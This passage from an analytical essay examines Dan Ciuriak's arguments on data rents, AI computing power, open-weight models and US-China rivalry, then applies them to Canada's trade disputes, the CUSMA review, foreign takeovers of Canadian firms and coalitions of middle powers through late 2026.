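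| **April 2026** | Leading AI models; 5,427 data centres | Electricity; critical minerals; 449 data centres |

China's advantages in 2023 were mainly in using AI. By 2026 Ciuriak was looking at what it takes to build and run it. In RCMI SITREP, he argued that this capital-heavy form of AI gives China an advantage in both the electricity to run models and the critical minerals to build hardware, though he gave no figures for its lead in either. China has already restricted exports of the minerals gallium, germanium and antimony, so the US and China can now each withhold something the other needs.

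Ciuriak took the data-centre figures from another author, and they count sites, so a small building full of ordinary servers counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Rohozinski cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that measures AI supercomputer performance instead, with about 75 percent of the world's total in the United States and 15 percent in China.

The United States has about 12 times as many data centre sites as China, but only five times the computing performance. The site count also understates the two countries' lead over the rest of the world, since together they have a little over half the world's data centres but an estimated 90 percent of its computing power. The performance estimate is uncertain because owners don't disclose every cluster.

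Ciuriak judged in April that the American lead in models was secure "for the moment", citing recent announcements about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

### Do open-weight models destroy the rents?

The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, briefly ranked first among open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and adapt it. Rohozinski gives the example of researchers in Montreal who trained a version of Qwen, another Chinese model, on 20 African languages.

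These models challenge Ciuriak's prediction that a few owners will collect most of the rents. Suppose customers value a task at $6 when the best closed model does it and at $4 when an open-weight model does it, and either model costs $1 to run. Without the open-weight model, the closed model's owner could charge up to $6 and keep $5. But many companies can host an open-weight model, and competition pushes its price down to about $1, which leaves customers $3 better off. To match that, the closed model's owner can charge no more than $3 and keep at most $2.

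That $2 equals the difference in quality between the two models, and the owner still has to pay for training out of it. The owner can therefore earn a great deal of money from a lead of a few months, but must keep spending to renew it. In Ciuriak's data loop, by contrast, a leader's advantage in theory grew by itself.

DeepSeek brought this problem to wide attention in January 2025. APF Canada's *China’s DeepSeek Rattles Markets, Forces Broad AI ‘Rethink’* quoted digital economy specialist Danielle Goldfarb as saying that the company's cheap model challenged the assumption that "massive amounts of money, energy, and compute" drive progress in AI. The enormous spending since suggests that the leading companies still hold that assumption. Cheaper training helps followers catch up, but it also lets a leader do more with the same chips.

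Rohozinski sees open weights as a Chinese strategy for gaining influence. They give other countries an alternative to American companies, whose terms of access an American president can change, and he argues that every new chip control makes that alternative more attractive. This doesn't fit easily with Ciuriak's theory that countries seek rents and rents bring power, since Chinese companies are giving up revenue from their models. Ciuriak could answer that a free model also reduces what American companies can charge. For a country that is behind, reducing a rival's rents may be the next best thing to collecting them. If that is the motive, Chinese companies should publish fewer of their best models as they catch up.

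### From data to computing power

In his January 2026 essay, Ciuriak maintains that data remains scarce even though DeepSeek cut the cost of training. On DeepSeek, he cites a 2025 policy brief by Bertin Martens for Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. But Martens gives reasons to doubt that data still protects its owners from competition. He describes how developers can extract knowledge from one another's models, for instance by training a new model on an existing model's answers. Governments then have to choose between allowing this free-riding, which promotes competition, and stopping it to protect the profits that pay for new models.

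Models' answers can replace original data only up to a point. Rohozinski cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of other models lose the rare cases first. Fresh human data should therefore keep some of its value.

But scarcity produces rent only when someone controls the scarce thing, and Ciuriak notes that Google and OpenAI both trained their models on most of the internet. "Two companies can exploit the same barrel of data," he writes. If every developer is running out of new text, none gains an advantage. The private records that Google or Alibaba hold about their users fit his theory much better, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all built leading models without starting from a large store of such records.

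Ciuriak's most general claim still holds after the move to computing power. In a 2020 paper on economic rents, Ciuriak argued that wealth goes to whoever owns the "essential and scarce factor of production" of the time. That factor can be chips or electricity as easily as data. The two periods are also partly continuous, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon have paid for many of the new data centres with profits from their older businesses.

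Ciuriak's explanation of China's rise needs more revision. It relied on China's huge population generating more data than America's. That advantage matters much less if generative AI "doesn't need people", and the United States has kept its lead in models despite having far fewer users at home. Population may still matter for putting AI to use, which Ciuriak saw as China's strength in 2023. China's size now helps it build models mainly through its power stations, its engineers and the money it can invest.

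## What does the conflict mean for Canada and other middle powers?

Canada is Ciuriak's main example of a small open economy, one that depends heavily on trade and is too small to move world prices. He describes the European Union as a coalition of 27 such economies. In his account, these economies depend on foreign platforms, produce too little data to build giant technology companies, and have more to lose from a tariff fight than the United States or China.

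### Why small open economies are exposed

In RCMI SITREP, Ciuriak argues that foreign companies cut their prices to keep selling in a market as large as the United States, and so pay part of an American tariff. He says they don't do this for small markets, where consumers pay the whole tariff. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in 2019 that American buyers had also paid almost all of the 2018 US tariffs.

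His argument about dependence on trade is stronger. He cites Costas Arkolakis and colleagues (2012), who showed that in many standard models a country's gain from trade depends on only two numbers:

gain from trade = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, and ε measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change. Suppose ε is 5. A country that spends 90 percent at home gains 2.1 percent of its income from trade, and one that spends 70 percent gains 6.9 percent. The second country would lose three times as much if trade stopped, so a large partner can demand more from it.

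Scale is another problem for data businesses. Ciuriak reasons that if $1 billion is too little to build a profitable one, then $100 billion spread over 100 companies could be wasted, while the same sum invested in one company might pay off.

### Electric vehicles and canola

In October 2024 Canada followed the United States in putting a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric vehicles. China responded in March 2025 with 100 percent tariffs on Canadian canola oil, canola meal and peas, and in August it added a charge of about 76 percent on canola seed. Meanwhile, the United States imposed tariffs on Canadian steel, aluminum and cars, even though Canada had sided with it against China.

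Ciuriak has given two incompatible accounts of the damage. In June 2025 he wrote that China's tariffs had wiped out a major market. In 2026 he called both countries' measures largely performative and said they were gone before they could do much harm.

Neither country fully lifted its tariffs. Under an agreement of January 2026, Canada admits 49,000 Chinese electric vehicles a year at its ordinary tariff of 6.1 percent and still applies the 100 percent tariff to any beyond that number. China agreed to cut its total tariff on canola seed to about 15 percent and to suspend the extra tariffs on canola meal and peas until at least the end of 2026, but kept the one on canola oil. Percival (2026) reported in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* that Prime Minister Mark Carney and President Xi Jinping agreed in November to ease restrictions on Canadian pork and seafood and on some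 Chinese steel and aluminum.

### The seven hypotheses

Ciuriak's 2025 paper for IE University proposes seven hypotheses about the geopolitics of data and AI:

1. Small open economies probably lost money on data because they lacked the scale to profit from it.
2. Data made it easier for multinationals to avoid tax, and the quarrel over taxing American platforms divided the democracies.
3. Generative AI favours energy-rich countries with small populations over the energy-poor EU.
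4. Data and predictive AI made Russia's information warfare more powerful.
5. Uncertainty favours states that can act quickly, above all China.
6. Small open economies need to act together.
7. Existing international institutions suit an earlier age, and countries need new ones.

For the first hypothesis, he uses figures from Rupert Allen, Wulong Gu and Ryan Macdonald (2025), who broke down growth in output per hour from 2000 to 2019. Multifactor productivity is the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

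| Percentage points a year | United States | Europe | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in data | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total growth, all sources | 1.90 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Ciuriak infers that data spending paid off only in the United States. He admits that this isn't proof, and half of the period predates the data age. The Canadian figure also suggests that Canada invested too little to lose much, which Ciuriak calls a silver lining.

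The Russian hypothesis relies partly on the claim that Russia used Facebook data from the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to promote Brexit and Trump's election. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries.

Ciuriak's main recommendation is that governments help companies that apply generative AI grow large. He also thinks governments should use state-led industrial policy to catch up in the older platform economy, and measure data by the economic rent it earns. He wants them to protect technical bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union until the great powers can cooperate again. He also proposes unofficial talks on interim arrangements for tariffs and currencies, so that the old economic order doesn't end in a crash.

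Ciuriak thinks the EU's main problem now is keeping and growing companies. In May 2025 it had 104 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), compared with 704 in the United States. He doubts that the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, will solve this problem, because he thinks they address Europe's earlier failure to build platforms.

### How far has Canada fallen behind?

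Ciuriak's most striking evidence is that Canada's output, converted into US dollars at each year's exchange rate, fell from 10.7 percent of US output in 2010 to 8.4 percent in 2022 and 7.4 percent in 2025. The figures in the last column of the table exclude the effect of currency movements.

| Year | Canada's GDP relative to America's | Canadian dollars per US dollar | Relative GDP at the 2010 exchange rate |
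|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9.7% | 1.17 | 11.0% |
| 2010 | 10.7% | 1.03 | 10.7% |
| 2022 | 8.4% | 1.30 | 10.6% |
| 2025 | 7.4% | 1.40 | 10.1% |

The weaker Canadian dollar accounts for nearly all of the fall between 2010 and 2022 that Ciuriak blames on the data-driven economy, and for about four-fifths of the fall between 2010 and 2025. The currency was unusually strong in 2010, when the commodities Canada exports were expensive. Adjusting for the exchange rate also turns the gain he credits to the knowledge economy, from 9.7 to 10.7 percent, into a small loss.

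Even at a constant exchange rate, Canada's output per person fell by roughly 15 percent relative to the American level after 2010, because its population grew about twice as fast as America's. This relative decline sped up after 2022, whereas Ciuriak's third hypothesis implies that Canada should have done better then because it exports energy and has few people for its size.

Canada's unicorn count is less alarming than Ciuriak suggests. In October 2025 Canada had 21 of the world's 1,290 unicorns, or 1.6 percent, and it produces about 1.8 percent of world output. A proportional share would be 23 or 24. Canada looks weak next to the United States, which has 56 percent of all unicorns, but so do nearly all other countries. The EU's economy is about nine times as large as Canada's, but it has only about five times as many unicorns. The count also leaves out publicly traded companies such as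 Shopify, Canada's largest technology company.

### The AI companies that left

Ciuriak gives four examples of AI companies that Canada lost:

- **DNNresearch:** Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, founded it at the University of Toronto. Google bought it in 2013, when it consisted of those three people and had no product.
- **Maluuba:** Microsoft bought this language-understanding company in 2017. RCMI SITREP names the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as its founder, but Bengio was an adviser. Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman started it with fellow students at the University of Waterloo.
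- **DarwinAI:** Apple bought this Waterloo company in 2024 and hired its co-founder Alexander Wong and other staff.
- **Tenstorrent:** This Toronto chip designer moved its legal home to the United States in 2024, while raising about $700 million. According to Ciuriak, a restriction on one of its American investors forced the move.

Canada lost something important when Google bought DNNresearch, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. But Google was mainly buying three researchers, and blocking the sale couldn't have made them stay. Tenstorrent had no foreign buyer, so there was no sale to block.

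### "Beads for Manhattan"

Canadians give technology companies their data in exchange for free use of search engines and social networks. Because no one pays money for the data, trade statistics value it at zero. In *Negotiating CUSMA on a Dog Day Afternoon* (spring 2026), Ciuriak calls this a "beads for Manhattan" deal, after the story that Dutch settlers bought the island for trinkets. He argues that the data must be worth much more than the services, because the exchange has made the companies enormously rich.

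Statistical agencies have tried to value data by adding up what companies spend on collecting and organising it. For the United States this gives about 0.7 percent of output. Ciuriak would add the rents, which he puts at a further 2.2 percent.

But high profits don't show that users got a bad deal, because both sides can gain from a trade. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up online services. The median answer was about $17,500 a year for all search engines and about $320 for social media. These answers are hypothetical, and the search figure measures the value of having any search engine at all, which is far more than the value of having Google instead of its nearest rival. Businesses gain too, since small exporters can reach foreign customers through the same platforms.

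Ciuriak's theory also implies that Canada would do better to charge for access to its data than to keep the data to itself. If data is worth most in very large collections, Canadian data is worth more to Google than to a Canadian start-up. Canada tried to charge through a 3 percent tax on large companies' digital revenues, but dropped it in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks. Parliament's budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about 0.05 percent of output a year.

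### From investing in data to refusing a deal

In a June 2019 brief, Ciuriak was hopeful about Canada, citing its good government, skilled AI researchers and cold climate, which helps cool server farms. He calculated that the federal government could borrow an extra C$150 billion over five years without raising its net debt above the 2018 level of about 28 percent of output, and he wanted it to invest on that scale in new technology. He also proposed data trusts, which would pool people's data much as banks pool savings, charge companies for using it and pay the contributors a dividend.

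The brief already warned about the digital chapter of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which guarantees that data can cross borders and forbids most requirements to store data locally. Ciuriak thought such clauses would entrench the leading companies, and that governments were accepting the clauses before understanding the risks.

In his 2023 chapter for the Brookings Institution, Ciuriak took a much more favourable view of the same clauses. He called them an insurance policy, because investors could be confident that data would keep moving within North America. As the United States restricted technology exports to China, the continent would also become the safest place to build a business that needed American technology. He called for an end to American national-security tariffs on Canada and Mexico, and for government purchasing to be open to companies from all three countries.

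By spring 2026 Ciuriak was advising Canada to refuse a bad renewal of CUSMA and "keep its data". He had good reason to reverse his position on CUSMA, since its value as insurance depended on Washington honouring it, and Washington had imposed tariffs despite the agreement. On data, he returned to his 2019 position. But American companies were also earning rents from Canadian data in 2023, and the Brookings chapter doesn't include those rents as a cost.

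Ciuriak cites a Bank of Canada projection that a 25 percent American tariff on everything would reduce Canada's output by 2.4 percent, and an Oxford Economics worst case of 1.8 percent. He describes this as one or two years of lost growth, so that Canadians would reach in 2030 the income they would otherwise have had in 2029. Output would remain about 2 percent lower in every later year unless Canada found a way to make up the difference, so the loss would be less temporary than his description suggests.

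He also claims that the concessions Washington wants would cost Canada more than refusing, but his own figures suggest that concessions on data would cost less. If American companies earned his estimated $610 billion of data rents from every country outside China in proportion to its output, about $13 billion a year would come from Canada, or 0.6 percent of Canadian output. To match the tariff losses, those rents would have to be three or four times as large, and Canada would have to capture all of them. This estimate is very rough, and AI may make data more valuable, but Ciuriak gives no figure for Canada.

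Refusing to renew CUSMA wouldn't release Canada from its data commitments either. The digital chapter stays in force as long as CUSMA does, so Canada would have to withdraw or renegotiate. Canada also made similar commitments in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), the trade pact that 11 Pacific countries signed after the United States pulled out of an earlier version.

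### Where CUSMA stands

The United States declined to extend CUSMA on July 1, 2026, which started a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement remains in force until 2036 unless a member withdraws. It shields around 90 percent of Canada's exports from American tariffs, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Before the Window Closes*.

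The two governments also negotiated over tariffs that CUSMA hadn't prevented. On August 19, BNN Bloomberg's *Carney to brief cabinet, premiers on trade deal with the U.S* (2026) reported that they had reached a deal the day before. Canada then walked away over last-minute terms, according to Global News' *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*. Percival reported that Carney said Washington wanted to restrict Canada's freedom to sign trade deals elsewhere, keep steep tariffs on some vehicles and weaken safeguards for Canadian language and culture. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, disputed parts of this account.

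Trump responded with 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian exports (Percival, *Canada Expects Trump to Lift Sweeping Tariffs Under Trade Deal*). Canada retaliated in September against a similar value of American goods. By December 2, Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15 (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Trump was threatening to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 percent on January 1.

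Canada refused a deal, as Ciuriak had advised, and CUSMA survived. But neither side cited data as a reason for the breakdown. Ciuriak could answer that Washington didn't need to demand data, because CUSMA already guarantees its flow across the border. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) had warned in May that "refusal is not a strategy" and urged Canada to present a plan of its own. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, has since told Parliament to prepare for a world without fully tariff-free trade with the United States.

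### Keeping companies in Canada

Ciuriak wants Canada to judge its economic policy by whether companies grow large and stay in the country. He argues that foreign investors once brought technology into Canada but now often come to take it out. When a foreign buyer acquires a start-up, nearby companies lose a source of skilled people and ideas. The founders have no reason to consider that loss when they sell, so he thinks the government should screen such purchases. Canada has moved in this direction, tightening its investment law in 2024 and adding economic security to the grounds for a national-security review in 2025.

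Economists disagree about how much foreign buyers matter. Blit (2026), in *Canada's Productivity Problem is a Superstar-Firm Problem*, agrees with Ciuriak that Canada's fundamental problem is a lack of extremely productive large companies. Atkinson (2026), in *Comfortable Decline*, blames low investment, low research spending, restrictive regulation and trade barriers between provinces, and rejects foreign investment as an explanation. Foreign direct investment reached C$96.8 billion in 2025, the most since 2007, but *Don't let the foreign investment numbers fool you* (Financial Post, 2026) points out that much foreign investment merely buys existing Canadian assets.

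*Takeovers are shifting control of Canadian firms abroad, survey shows* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that most companies kept operations in Canada after a foreign takeover, but only 30 percent said they had expanded. Without a comparison group of similar companies that stayed Canadian-owned, it is unclear whether 30 percent is low.

Screening can also discourage people from starting companies. A one-in-ten chance of selling a company for $100 million is worth $10 million on average to its founder. If Canada allows only domestic buyers and they would pay $50 million, that chance is worth $5 million, and some founders will start their companies in the United States instead. Helping companies grow avoids this problem but costs money. The federal government's 2024 plan for AI computing power offered C$2 billion over five years, one seventy-fifth of what Ciuriak had proposed for technology in 2019.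 A national AI strategy followed in June 2026.

The government can also help as a customer. Canada plans to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence by 2035, but its defence companies' domestic sales of core goods and services amount to 0.26 percent of GDP. Ciuriak sees the gap as a measure of how many companies Canada must build, but this overstates the task because much of a defence budget pays for soldiers and bases.

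### Can middle powers act together?

Ciuriak thinks small open economies have three choices. They can side with a great power and become its pawn, play the powers off against each other and risk attack from both, or form a coalition. He favours a coalition that begins with the EU and the CPTPP countries. Carney has proposed linking the two to create a trading bloc of 1.5 billion people.

Two earlier agreements are useful precedents for cooperating without the United States. After the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, Canada and the EU created a substitute, which now has 60 members, including China. The Pacific countries also completed their trade pact without the United States, and it would still give Canada and Mexico fairly open trade with each other if CUSMA ended.

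But those arrangements required little of their members, whereas resisting American tariffs is expensive. Each country also gains by making its own deal, because its exporters can take customers from countries that still face the tariffs. Trump has threatened to double tariffs on countries that resist together. In 2025 Britain, Japan and the EU each negotiated separately with Washington and reached a deal, and by November 2026 Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, described her country's separate talks as "very far along". Canada has also been hedging, easing trade with China while it seeks a deal with Trump.

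A coalition would find it easier to defend trade rules than to win data rents. The CPTPP favours free data flows, while EU privacy law restricts transfers to countries with weaker protection, so the members would first have to agree on which data rules to defend. Even then, pooling their data might not be enough to win rents. Ciuriak points out that data already moved freely within the EU, yet Europe produced none of the giant data companies.
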